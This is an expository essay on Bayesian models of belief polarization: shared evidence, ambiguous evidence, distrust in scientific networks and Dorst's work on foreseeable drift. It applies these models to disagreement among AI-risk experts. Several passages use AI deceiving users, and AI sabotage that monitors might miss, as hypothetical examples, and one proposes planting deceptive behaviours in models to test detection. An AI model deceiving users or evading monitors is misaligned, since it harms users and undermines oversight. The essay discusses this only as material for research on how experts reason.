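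In the laboratory, 48 undergraduates played this as a game with urns, in groups of six. Each player saw one private draw of a coloured ball, which was 75 percent reliable about the first unknown, and then 14 public draws. When all the public draws concerned the second unknown, a Bayesian Ann and Ben would be at 62.5 and 37.5 percent after the first public draw, and would approach 75 and 25 percent as further draws made the second unknown nearly certain. The players' disagreement also tended to grow in this case. When the public draws covered both unknowns, disagreement tended to shrink because the shared evidence eventually outweighed the private draw.

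In a last round, the players saw the total of everyone's earlier bets, which was enough for them to work out what the others had seen. By Aumann's reasoning they should then have agreed, but in 9 of the 24 games they didn't. Although good reasoning was enough to drive the players apart, they stayed apart mostly because of poor reasoning. On average, players gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's, even though the majority was right in 21 games. Most of this imbalance came from about a fifth of the players, who had made an unjustified bet in the first round, before anyone had useful evidence. They gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of other people's. The rest favoured their own information only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance.

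### What a single scale rules out

All these examples need a second variable because Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved that shared evidence cannot move two Bayesians in opposite directions on a single scale if they agree on the likelihoods. Their theorem defines movement by first-order stochastic dominance. A distribution moves up if the probability of exceeding a threshold rises for at least one threshold and falls for none.

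The reason takes only a few steps. Let ℓ(x) be the probability of the signal if answer x is true, and let E₁ and E₂ be the probabilities that the two people gave to the signal beforehand. Bayes' rule multiplies the first person's credence in each answer by ℓ(x)/E₁, and the second person's by ℓ(x)/E₂. If the first person's distribution moves down, their credence in the lowest answer cannot fall and their credence in the highest cannot rise:

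ℓ(lowest) ≥ E₁ ≥ ℓ(highest)

If the second person's distribution moves up, the reverse must hold:

ℓ(highest) ≥ E₂ ≥ ℓ(lowest)

Both lines can be true only if all four quantities are equal, in which case neither person changes their credence in the lowest or highest answer. The same argument applies to the next answers inward, and so on, so neither person changes any credence.

Weaker kinds of divergence are still possible, as Danenberg notes. Suppose the possible outcomes of AI are no harm, serious harm and extinction, scored 0, 1 and 2. An optimist gives them probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and a pessimist gives them 10, 40 and 50 percent. If evidence then rules out serious harm, the optimist's average score falls from 0.6 to 0.33 and the pessimist's rises from 1.4 to 1.67, so their averages move apart. But both now give extinction a higher probability, up from 10 to 17 percent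 for the optimist and from 50 to 83 percent for the pessimist.

P(doom) is a credence in a yes-or-no claim, which is the simplest case. If the same evidence makes one expert more worried and another less worried, and both follow Bayes' rule, they must disagree about how probable that evidence was if catastrophe will happen, if it won't, or both.

### A patched deception

Such a disagreement could arise over AI if a laboratory reported that it had caught one of its models deceiving users and trained the behaviour away. People who believe that tests miss many problems like the ones they find would take the report as a sign that many undiscovered deceptions remain, while people who believe that tests catch nearly everything would take it as a sign that the laboratory's precautions work.

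Suppose that two experts agree on how likely such a report would be in each of four situations.

| | Catastrophe is coming | No catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|
| K is true | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| K is false | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first expert starts with a 20 percent credence in catastrophe and gives K 90 percent. The second starts at 1 percent and gives K 10 percent. Both treat K and catastrophe as independent before the report. To find the likelihood ratio, each expert averages the figures in each column, weighted by their credence in K. For the first expert:

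P(report | catastrophe) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

P(report | no catastrophe) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

The ratio is 0.75/0.42, or about 1.79. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by this gives 0.446, which is a credence of 31 percent. For the second expert:

P(report | catastrophe) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

P(report | no catastrophe) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58

This time the ratio is about 0.60, so the prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 164, and the credence falls to 0.6 percent. The report widens the gap between the experts' odds from a factor of about 25 to a factor of 73.

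Whether the report makes people more or less worried depends only on their credence in K. With these figures, people become more worried if that credence is above about 43 percent and less worried if it is below, regardless of how worried they were before. The report changes each expert's credence in K only slightly, from 90 to 89 percent for the first and from 10 to 7 percent for the second.

If the laboratory had tested the model and found nothing, the experts would have moved closer together, with the first falling to 10 percent and the second rising to 1.5 percent. Reflection therefore still holds for both experts, and Dorst points out that no standard Bayesian model of this kind can explain predictable polarization.

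### From two people to two camps

In the example, the worried expert believed K and the other did not. If their beliefs about K had been swapped, the same report would have brought their estimates of catastrophe closer together. An expert who put catastrophe at 20 percent and K at 10 percent would have fallen to 13 percent, and one who put catastrophe at 1 percent and K at 90 percent would have risen to 1.8 percent. If belief in K were unrelated to worry about AI, as many pairs of experts would move closer together as further apart. An explanation of the split between camps therefore has to show why people who expect catastrophe also tend to believe K.

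In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) make this distinction between pairs and populations and offer an explanation that involves no bias. They start from a study by the psychologist Scott Plous, who gave people an article about a false alarm that briefly put American nuclear forces on heightened alert. Officials spotted the error within three minutes. After reading the article, supporters of nuclear deterrence became more convinced that it was safe, and opponents became more convinced that it wasn't.

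A near miss can reassure someone who thinks backup safeguards matter most and alarm someone who thinks the main system should never fail. But most of Plous's subjects already knew about the false alarm. Benoît and Dubra suggest that near misses like this one had already turned people who trusted safeguards into supporters and people who distrusted them into opponents, so the new article repeated the kind of evidence that had divided them.

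The patched-deception figures can illustrate this sorting. Suppose two experts both start with a 10 percent credence in catastrophe and disagree only about K. They then read a series of reports that are independent of one another given K and the eventual outcome.

| Reports of patched deception | Expert who began with K at 90% | Expert who began with K at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 6.3% |
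| 2 | 27% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 39% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 53% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 94% | 18% |

The two experts agreed about catastrophe before the first report. That report left the one who believes K more worried than the other, and the second report increased their disagreement. An observer who met them only after the first report might wrongly think that each was interpreting the second to suit an existing opinion about catastrophe.

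The split does not last. From the fourth report on, the less worried expert becomes more worried, because an unbroken run of reports is most likely if K is true and catastrophe is coming. The four situations in the example produce such reports at four different rates, so with enough reports the experts would eventually learn which situation they were in. Benoît and Dubra similarly prove that opinions in their own model converge in the long run, even though particular findings continue to divide people in the meantime.

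They also state two conditions that evidence must meet to split a population. It must be equivocal, meaning that it supports the claim if one answer to the background question is true and counts against it if the other is. It must also resemble earlier evidence, in that the earlier evidence supported the claim more strongly under the same answer that makes the new evidence support it. If both conditions hold and everyone has seen the same earlier evidence, everyone whose credence is above a certain level becomes more confident in the claim, and everyone below that level becomes less confident. Evidence that is equivocal in some new way splits people within each camp and leaves the gap between the camps roughly unchanged.

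The same theory suggests why mixed findings on the death penalty might divide people. If murders fall in half of the states that adopt it, that is evidence that it works if states adopt it because murders are already rising, but evidence against it if they adopt it for unrelated political reasons and murders would have fallen nearly everywhere anyway.

Some experimental results fit Benoît and Dubra's theory. Plous found that people who thought the working safeguards were what mattered became more confident in deterrence, while people who stressed the breakdown became less confident. Miller and colleagues found that a population polarized over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, where they guessed the arguments were less familiar. Benoît and Dubra warn against reading too much into these results, since the experiments were not designed to test their theory. The theory also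 predicts that people with strong opinions polarize more, but Kuhn and Lao did not find this.

Their theory implies that AI experts who have all read the same papers are especially likely to split over the next paper of the same kind, because reading those papers has already divided them by background belief. This holds only if the shared evidence is equivocal, and some of it probably isn't. For example, a sudden jump in what AI systems can do might lead both camps to expect powerful AI sooner.

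### Judging a study by its conclusion

These models show that polarization could be rational, but the students in 1979 may still have reasoned badly. They rated studies partly by what the studies found. Lord and his colleagues accepted this, since a reader may reasonably doubt a report of a virgin birth or a herbal cure for cancer because of what it reports. They objected that the students then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it, which on this view meant counting their prior twice.

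Suppose a study has a 50 percent chance of being sound. Sound studies get the right answer 95 percent of the time, and unsound ones get it 50 percent of the time. A supporter who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that deterrence is real reads a study that finds no deterrence. By Bayes' rule, she should lower the chance that the study is sound from 50 to 32 percent. If the study had found deterrence, she should have raised it to 61 percent. So she is right to trust a study that finds deterrence more than one that doesn't, and an opponent who puts the chance of deterrence at 20 percent is right to do the opposite.

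But reading both studies should not make her more confident in deterrence. Her likelihood ratio is 0.275/0.725 for the first study and 0.725/0.275 for the second, so the two cancel and she ends at 80 percent, where she began. This calculation already includes the discount for the unwelcome study.

If she instead calculates the force of each study from her new quality ratings of 32 and 61 percent, she applies the discount a second time. The study against deterrence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.56, and the study for it has a ratio of 3.4. Together they raise her confidence in deterrence to 88 percent, and the same error lowers the opponent's from 20 to 12 percent.

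Alice and Bob reached the same figures in the model of Jern and his colleagues without making any error. Alice could learn something from the conflict between the studies because she had a view about the expert consensus, while the supporter who double-counts has no such view and has learned nothing. Anyone who saw only the before and after figures could not tell Alice from the supporter.

Jern and his colleagues answer the charge of double counting with their medical puzzle. A Bayesian who already thinks one disease is likely uses that belief to dismiss one test result, and ends up more confident in the same diagnosis. This takes a single application of Bayes' rule, so the belief isn't counted twice. They agree that people can take this too far. A student who judged the unwelcome study flawed and then ignored it completely, without allowing for the chance that it was right, would end up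 overconfident.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defended a different part of the students' behaviour, the extra effort they spent on evidence against their views. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people took longer over arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. Kelly compares this to how scientists look for faulty equipment or some other explanation when a result conflicts with a well-supported theory, but don't usually check a result they expected as carefully.

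If the search turns up a real flaw, the person learns of another possible explanation for the finding, and how far a finding supports a hypothesis depends partly on what else could explain it. Two people who start with the same two studies can therefore end up with different evidence, because each has found flaws mainly in the study they disliked. Given everything they know, each may be reasonable in becoming more confident. This would explain why the students moved in the same direction after seeing the results alone and diverged only after reading the methods and criticisms.

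Kelly's defence holds only if people who know that they search unevenly allow for the flaws they didn't look for. Suppose that 40 percent of studies contain a serious flaw, and that a careful reader finds it 80 percent of the time while a quick reader finds it 20 percent of the time. A study in which no flaw was found still has a 12 percent chance of being flawed after a careful reading, and a 35 percent chance after a quick one. Someone who reads unwelcome studies carefully and welcome ones quickly, then treats both as equally sound when no flaw turns up, is therefore too confident in the welcome ones.

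Both sides of the AI debate should make the same allowance. A sceptic may search a report of deception for signs that the researchers set up an artificial situation, and a worried researcher may search just as hard for reasons to discount a clean test result. Both may find real problems. But before concluding that the other side's evidence is weaker because they found more problems with it, each should ask how closely they examined their own.

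### Where the background beliefs come from

If the camps differ because they disagree about K, we still need to explain why they disagree about K. In Benoît and Dubra's model, people begin with the same priors, but their background beliefs differ because they have had different evidence, perhaps through their education. An engineer who has seen small faults turn out to be the visible part of large ones would give K a high credence, while one who has worked with tests that caught nearly everything would give it a low one. Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that the puzzle is then why such people don't share the experiences that shaped them, since doing so should bring agreement.

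Experts may also start with different priors about K, and may then have no further evidence to exchange. Third, people may decide what to think about K based on what they already think about catastrophe, an explanation many psychologists would favour. A sceptic who hears about a deceptive model might conclude that tests must be catching most problems, because the alternative is unwelcome. The figures in the patched-deception example would be the same, but the background belief would result from the very bias it was supposed to replace as an explanation. These models are also open to the charge that they could be used to excuse almost any response, since a modeller can choose a suitable background belief after the fact.

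Researchers can check whether the background belief came first. Plous's question about safeguards and breakdowns referred to the incident itself, so his subjects could answer it only after reading the article, and their answers may have been rationalizations. The experiments with disease charts and urns avoid this problem because the experimenters supplied the background information. With AI experts, researchers would need to record views on questions like K before a new finding appeared, then see whether those views predicted who became more worried.

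Benoît and Dubra also recommend reducing a disagreement by offering evidence on the background question instead of more evidence on the main one. For K, a laboratory could train deceptive behaviours into a set of models, give the models to testers who didn't know what to look for, and count how many of the behaviours they found. If the testers found 95 percent, people who believed K would have reason to worry less about the next patched deception, and if they found 20 percent, the sceptics would have reason to worry more. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, so the two camps could still disagree about what the count meant.

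## Uncertain reliability and networks of trust

In the patched-deception example, both experts knew how often such reports would appear in each situation, so they would eventually have agreed after seeing enough of them. AI researchers rarely know this much. They are unsure how well a safety test tracks real danger, and they learn most results from other people, whom they trust to different degrees. Either kind of uncertainty can keep a disagreement going no matter how much evidence arrives.

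### When nobody is sure what a test measures

Acemoglu and colleagues showed that slight uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can permanently prevent agreement. Their simplest example has two possible answers and a stream of signals that each take one of two values.

Suppose two researchers want to know whether a training method makes AI models honest, and each trained model passes or fails an honesty test. The first researcher starts with a credence of 33 percent that the method works, and the second with 67 percent. The first expects 70 percent of models to pass if the method works and 30 percent if it doesn't, while the second expects 75 and 25 percent. Each is 99 percent sure that their own figures are right to within one percentage point. They give the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the test is uninformative, in which case any pass rate is equally likely. The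 table shows their credences after unlimited testing.

| Long-run pass rate | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | nearly 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 33% | nearly 0% |

The first researcher thinks a pass rate of 70 percent is about 5,000 times more probable if the method works than if it doesn't. The second researcher predicted either 75 or 25 percent, so she concludes that the test is uninformative and returns to her prior. Whatever the pass rate, they finish at least 33 percentage points apart. Before testing starts, each is 99 percent sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other won't.

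Acemoglu and colleagues find that the gap stays this wide even when the expected pass rates are almost the same, as long as the margins around those rates don't overlap. It can be sensible to stop trusting a test that produces surprising results. Inspectors who found nuclear residue at three sites in a country would suspect a weapons programme, but they would suspect their instruments if they found it everywhere.

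The second researcher's reaction is extreme, however, because she treats a pass rate of 70 percent as worthless although it is much closer to 75 than to 25. If her doubts faded smoothly on either side of the expected rate, she would still count 70 percent as evidence that the method works, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how probable she thought large surprises were. With thin-tailed doubts, such as a normal distribution, large surprises are so improbable that slight uncertainty leaves almost no disagreement. With fat-tailed doubts, some disagreement lasts, but it may be small. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, two people with even priors who expect pass rates of 70 and 75 percent finish about one percentage point apart, but they finish about 26 points apart if they expect 60 and 90 percent.

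Slight uncertainty can therefore leave a large disagreement, but only if it takes certain forms. Danenberg adds that the result is about how much disagreement remains, not which way each person's beliefs move. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate, so a few years of growing agreement between the AI camps would not guarantee lasting agreement.

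### Discounting colleagues who disagree

Doctors have argued for decades over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides treat patients and read the same articles, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects its critics of serving industry. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) uses this dispute to introduce a model in which honest scientists with the same goals split into lasting camps.

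Each scientist in the model repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as two treatments. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time, but not whether B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Scientists start with random credences that B is better. In each round, those with credences above 50 percent try B a fixed number of times, while the others use A and learn nothing new. Everyone then sees everyone's results. If they all take the results at face value, the group always reaches a consensus, usually the right one. It reaches the wrong one if early bad luck persuades everybody to stop trying B.

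O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. Suppose Ian reports a result E to Jill, who isn't sure that it really occurred. She updates her credence in the hypothesis H, that B is better, by a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × P′(E) + P(H | not E) × P′(not E)

P′(E) is her credence, after hearing Ian, that the result occurred. It depends on d, the distance between their credences in H, and on a multiplier m that sets how quickly distrust grows:

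P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

If they agree completely, d is 0 and Jill accepts the result as certain. Writing k for min(1, d × m) and substituting the second formula into the first gives a simpler form:

new P(H) = (1 − k) × P(H | E) + k × P(H)

Jill's credence moves only part of the way to the value the evidence would justify if she trusted it, and k is the fraction of that distance it doesn't cover. Once d reaches 1/m, her credence doesn't change at all.

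In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, B succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better. Ian starts out 60 percent confident that B is better, tries it ten times, sees seven successes and rises to 88 percent. Jill starts at 30 percent. If she fully trusted Ian's result, she would rise to 68 percent, but with m = 2 she discounts it by 60 percent and reaches only 45 percent. The gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 points, so she will trust his next result less. If he sees seven successes again, she will still rise just past 50 percent and start trying B herself.

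If Jill had started at 20 percent, the first result would have raised her to 27 percent, 61 points below Ian. With m = 2, she ignores anyone more than 50 points away, so none of his later results could change her view. A ten-point difference in her starting view can therefore determine whether she joins the other camp or permanently ignores it.

O'Connor and Weatherall also study a more hostile version, which they call anti-updating:

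P′(E) = max(0, 1 − d × m × (1 − P(E)))

When the distance between Jill and Ian exceeds 1/m, his report of a result now makes her think the result less likely to have occurred. In the example, his second report of seven successes would lower her credence from 27 to 23 percent. When Jill only ignores distant colleagues, her credence stays where it was when she stopped listening, so the doubters in a divided group hold various low credences. With anti-updating, the doubters fall below 1 percent and the other camp rises above 99 percent.

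The simulations covered groups of 2 to 20 scientists, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. When scientists ignored distant colleagues, half of all runs ended in polarization, 40 percent in a correct consensus and 10 percent in a false one. The conditions for a split are more informative than these shares, which depend heavily on the settings O'Connor and Weatherall chose and on the rule that even one dissenter makes a group polarized. Lasting camps form only if m is above 1, so that scientists far enough apart have no influence on each other, and if every doubter is at least 1/m away from the convinced. When m is exactly 1, the group always agrees in the end, though it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. A larger advantage for B makes splits less common, but if trust is low enough they happen in almost every run.

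In the model, a wrong view survives because the people who hold it have stopped gathering evidence and distrust those who still do. Something similar could happen if researchers who think deceptive AI is a distraction do no experiments on it and discount the results of those who do. But in the model only the camp that doesn't experiment can stay wrong, because scientists who wrongly favoured B would keep trying it and discover their mistake from their own failures. In the dispute over AI, either camp could stay wrong, because nobody can try out the future repeatedly and count the catastrophes. The model fits narrower questions better, such as whether a particular safety technique works.

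### Learning whom to trust

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, trust follows from the distance between two people's current beliefs, whatever their past record. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, describes a program called Laputa in which agents learn how reliable their sources are. If t is an agent's average estimate of the chance that a source is right, a message in favour of a claim changes the agent's odds as follows:

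posterior odds = prior odds × t / (1 − t)

An agent moves toward the claims of a source with t above 50 percent and away from those of a source with t below 50 percent, which it thinks is wrong more often than right. Each message also changes t, which rises if the agent expected the message and falls if the message was a surprise.

Olsson describes two sincere agents who both lean towards a claim but whose trust in each other, t, is only 38 percent. Both argue for the claim, and each takes the other's support as evidence against it. One loses enough confidence to start arguing against the claim. The other, still distrustful, treats those arguments as support for it. They end up almost certain of opposite conclusions and trust each other even less.

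In larger groups, sincere agents who trusted each other all became more confident of the view they already leaned towards, while those who distrusted each other split into camps. The program gave only averages across many groups, so Olsson inferred the split partly from watching individual groups on screen.

In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter assume that a source is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or unreliable, and reports in favour of the hypothesis with a fixed probability a, whether or not it is true. Distrust can then reduce a report's influence to almost nothing but can't reverse it, so a single report always moves two people in the same direction, however much their trust differs.

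Two conflicting reports can still move their beliefs further apart. Suppose a is 0.4, and one source reports for the hypothesis while another reports against it. Alice gives the first source a 60 percent chance of being reliable and the second a 40 percent chance, and Bob does the reverse. Her likelihood ratio for the two reports together is 2.25, while his is 0.76. If she starts at 75 percent and he starts at 25, she rises to 87 percent and he falls to 20.

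If Bob had started at 75 percent and Alice at 25, the same reports would have brought them closer together. If every combination of trust levels were equally likely, at most a quarter of pairs would polarize. Henderson and Gebharter also doubt that their model explains the capital punishment experiment, because the students had no reason to trust one invented study more than the other before reading them. The model fits people with settled views about particular newspapers, witnesses or laboratories.

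### When distrust follows from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule often requires you to trust a source less because it disagrees with you, just as it allowed the supporter of capital punishment to trust an unwelcome study less. The surer you were of the claim the source denies, the more trust it should lose. In Henderson and Gebharter's model with a = 0.5, if Jill gives a source a 50 percent chance of being reliable and it then denies a claim she was 90 percent sure of, she should lower that chance to 17 percent. If she was only 60 percent sure of the claim, she should lower it to 44 percent. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) cites experiments by Collins and colleagues, which found that people do lower their opinion of a source that tells them something unexpected.

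This adjustment can't polarize two Bayesians on the claim itself if they start with the same trust in every source. Henderson and Gebharter show that a person's likelihood ratio for the claim depends on their initial trust but not on their initial credence in the claim. Two people who differ only in that credence will therefore always move in the same direction.

A later example of Olsson's seems to contradict this. Mary gives a claim 75 percent and John gives it 25 percent. They have the same opinion of a source's reliability, and on average expect it to be right half the time. The source then repeatedly asserts the claim. Its first message leaves both credences unchanged, but Mary's estimate of the source's reliability rises to about 51 percent and John's falls to about 49. After 20 steps, Mary is almost certain that the claim is true and John that it is false.

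This result comes from a simplification in Laputa, which treats the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source as unrelated after each message, even though the message has connected them. John should now think the source more likely to be reliable if the claim is true than if it is false. A Bayesian who kept track of this connection would stay at 25 percent however often the message was repeated. He would learn from the repeated messages that the source is consistent, but a truthful source asserting a true claim would explain them just as well as a misleading source asserting a false one. John instead trusts the source less because he doubts the claim, then doubts the claim more because he trusts the source less, which is the same mistake made by the reader who discounted an unwelcome study twice.

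If John and Mary had trusted the source differently from the start, they could have diverged without any such error. With a t of 46 percent for John and 54 percent for Mary, a single message would lower his credence from 25 to 22 percent and raise hers from 75 to 78. Different initial trust may also help explain the results of simulations by Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018). Olsson reports that all 285 kinds of group they tried in Laputa polarized to some degree, even when the agents did not update their trust.

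Laputa's agents also treat messages from different colleagues as independent even after those colleagues have influenced one another, which ideal reasoners would not do. Olsson defends this as a useful idealization and says nobody has shown that it biases the results in a particular direction. Pallavicini and her colleagues suspect that the agents are also irrational because disagreement never leads them to doubt their own inquiries. Olsson answers that groups can polarize even when none of their members conducts inquiries.

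O'Connor and Weatherall assume their discount for distance instead of deriving it, and they call it justifiable but don't claim it is rational. They point out that one can always find beliefs about Ian that make Jill's discount agree with Bayes' rule. But these beliefs can be hard to defend. To ignore his result completely, she must think he was just as likely to report it if it hadn't occurred, and to anti-update, she must think he was more likely to report it if it hadn't.

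Such suspicion may be reasonable towards an organisation like the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the heads of tobacco firms set up in 1954 and which spread misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall cite work by Holman and Bruner in which scientists form better beliefs if they can learn to ignore a biased source. Distrusting a colleague only because they hold a different opinion is much harder to justify. Someone can be wrong about what an experiment means for the future of AI and still report its results accurately.

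Pittard (2017), in *Disagreement, reliability, and resilience*, argues that what matters is which reasons may legitimately support an estimate of someone's reliability. Their record on other questions is a safer basis for that estimate than the disputed question itself. If Ian's earlier experiments have replicated, Jill has a reason to believe his data that doesn't depend on who is right about B. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from those of most other sources, and asking a neutral group to review the evidence when two camps no longer believe each other.

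### What the shape of the network adds

The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model all see every result, but distrust alone is enough to divide them. The basic model, without distrust, ends in consensus even when scientists hear from only some of their colleagues. Pallavicini and her colleagues likewise ruled out the density of connections as the cause of polarization in Laputa.

The network can still affect how long agreement takes and whether the group agrees on the truth. When everyone hears everything at once, a few unlucky early results can persuade the whole group to abandon the better option. With fewer connections, some people may keep testing it long enough to discover the mistake. Angere and Olsson review four studies and conclude that dense communication harms a group's performance in a wide range of cases. More contact between the AI camps might therefore speed up agreement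 without making it more accurate, and it would do little good if neither side believed what it heard.

Trust can also spread a split from one topic to others. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a model of this in which people judge a source by how much they agree with it.

### Measuring trust among AI researchers

Applying these models to AI would require separate data on what researchers read and whether they believe it. Citations are a poor substitute, because researchers cite some work they reject and don't cite everything they read. A survey could ask researchers which groups' reports they had read in the past year and how likely they think each group is to report a result accurately. It should ask separately how much they trust each group's interpretation of its results.

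An experiment could estimate the discount directly. Researchers would state their credence in a narrow claim, such as whether a monitoring method catches most deliberate sabotage by AI systems. They would then read the same new result, attributed at random to an author known to share their view or to one known to reject it. (The authors could be real people who consent, or invented ones with described opinions.) Comparing the shifts in log-odds would show how much influence a result loses as the reader's and author's views grow further apart. O'Connor and Weatherall's model predicts slow agreement if a result always keeps some influence, and lasting camps if readers ignore distant authors altogether. If readers' credence moves against the result, they are anti-updating.

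The experimenters would also need to follow the same people over time, to learn whether distrust came before the disagreement or grew out of it. Online debates offer only indirect evidence. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) analysed discussions on a Reddit forum where users say when a reply has changed their mind. Replies were more likely to succeed if they conceded a point and less likely to if they challenged the other person's assumptions. One possible explanation is that signs of agreement build trust, but the study did not measure trust, and people may concede more to those who are already wavering. Among AI forecasters, peers' changes of mind are strong cruxes, meaning that news of them would shift a forecaster's own credence, so it is important to know whose changes of mind each camp would take seriously.

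## Ambiguous evidence and polarization that can be predicted

In the Bayesian models described so far, two people's views can diverge, but Reflection means that neither person can expect their own view to shift in a particular direction on average. Dorst thinks this leaves out the most familiar kind of polarization, in which people can predict roughly how their views will change. He argues that such people can be rational if we drop the assumption that a rational person always knows which credence is rational.

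### Drift that people can foresee

Dorst gives ordinary examples. Before reading books by Steven Pinker and Thomas Piketty, he could predict that Pinker's would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty's less. Someone who spends an hour looking up the causes of a new pain can expect to end up more worried. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford, where most students accepted a distinction between kinds of truth, and Harvard, where most rejected it. He had no opinion about the distinction, but once he chose Oxford he could predict that he would come to accept it. Yet choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about whether the distinction was sound.

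It is hard to pinpoint when Reflection fails in such a history. Dorst points out that it must fail somewhere, because if each credence equalled the expected value of the next, the first would equal the expected value of the last.

These examples show that people drift, but not that the drift is rational. A defender of the standard models can reply that Cohen's friends simply swayed him. It is also hard to prove that any particular person should expect to drift. In one study of students, for example, 30.3 percent became more liberal and 16.8 percent became more conservative.

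Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives a stricter proof, using party-line opinions. Nathan is 50 percent confident that abortion is wrong and 50 percent confident that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between them. He is therefore 50 percent confident that the claims are either both true or both false. He is about to immerse himself in politics, and he knows that most people who do so end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he gives each of these outcomes a 40 percent chance, and expects to be at least 70 percent confident in whichever pair of views he adopts. His expected future credence that the claims are both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, which violates Reflection because his current credence is 50 percent.

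A reader objected that Nathan might become more confident of the link when he learned the parties' positions. Dorst replied that anyone about to enter politics already knows them. He also has a more general argument, which lets Nathan start with any opinion about how the claims are related. It uses covariance, which is the probability that both claims are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. For a standard Bayesian,

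current covariance = expected future covariance + covariance of the two future credences

If Nathan expects his future opinions on abortion and guns to be positively correlated, the last term is positive. He must then expect to see the claims as less closely connected later than he does now. Dorst thinks Nathan obviously doesn't expect this.

But there is an ordinary reason why he might. Suppose Nathan believes that one party is right on 80 percent of issues and the other on 20 percent, without knowing which is which. He is then 68 percent confident that the claims are either both true or both false. If he later becomes sure which party is more reliable, he will be 80 percent confident of its position on each issue and treat the claims as independent. His credence that they are both true or both false will still be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. He ends up with party-line opinions, as he expected,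 and never violates Reflection. Dorst's argument therefore works only against people who don't already suspect that one party is much more reliable than the other.

### The value of evidence

To ask whether foreseeable drift could be rational, Dorst needs a standard that doesn't assume Reflection, so he uses the value of evidence. A person values an update if, for any decision they might face, they would rather use their later credences than their current ones. This is equivalent to expecting the later credences to be at least as accurate as the current ones on every question, by any reasonable measure. It is also equivalent to being safe from a certain kind of Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

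His other central idea is that evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that someone who has seen it can rationally be unsure what credence is rational. This is different from being unsure what one's credence is. A juror may know that she is 60 percent confident of a defendant's guilt and still wonder whether she should be 40 percent confident.

Ambiguous evidence is also different from weak evidence. Suppose one urn holds a black marble and a red marble, and a second urn holds two red marbles. Someone picks an urn by coin toss and draws a red marble from it. The draw is only weak evidence that the marble came from the second urn, but everyone can work out that the right credence is exactly 2/3.

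Dorst's first theorem (3.1) is that when evidence is never ambiguous, a person values an update if and only if their credences obey Reflection. Anyone who thinks foreseeable drift can be rational must therefore give up either the value of evidence or the assumption that evidence is always unambiguous. According to Dorst, earlier models that allowed such drift, including O'Connor and Weatherall's model of distrust, gave up the value of evidence.

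In the other direction, Theorem 3.2 states that if an update may leave a person with ambiguous evidence, and at least one possible prior values that update, then infinitely many priors value it and yet violate Reflection. So if rational updates are the ones people should value, foreseeable drift can be rational exactly when evidence can be ambiguous. The theorem doesn't imply that everyone who meets ambiguous evidence will drift.

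The theorems also don't settle whether rational evidence is ever ambiguous. The philosopher Bernhard Salow, who inspired Dorst, used the same connection to argue that it never is, the opposite of Dorst's conclusion.

### A search for a missing word

In Dorst's main example, Haley sees a string of letters with gaps, such as P?A?ET ("planet"), and has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits. She sees a string with a solution if a fair coin landed heads, and one without if it landed tails. Her credence in heads is therefore the same as her credence that there is a word, and it starts at 1/2. If there is a word, she has an even chance of finding it.

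In a standard Bayesian model, Haley learns only whether she found a word. If she did, her credence rises to 1. If she didn't, it falls to 1/3, because she misses a word in one of every three failed searches. Her expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as Reflection requires.

Dorst thinks this leaves out the nagging feeling of having missed something obvious. In his model, strings that have a solution also look "word-like", and Haley should respond to this quality even though she can't be certain whether a given string has it.

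| What happens | Chance | Rational credence, standard model | Rational credence, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The last figure is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 58 percent. Before she sees the string, Haley should expect her rational credence to rise by about eight percentage points on average, even though she knows the coin is fair.

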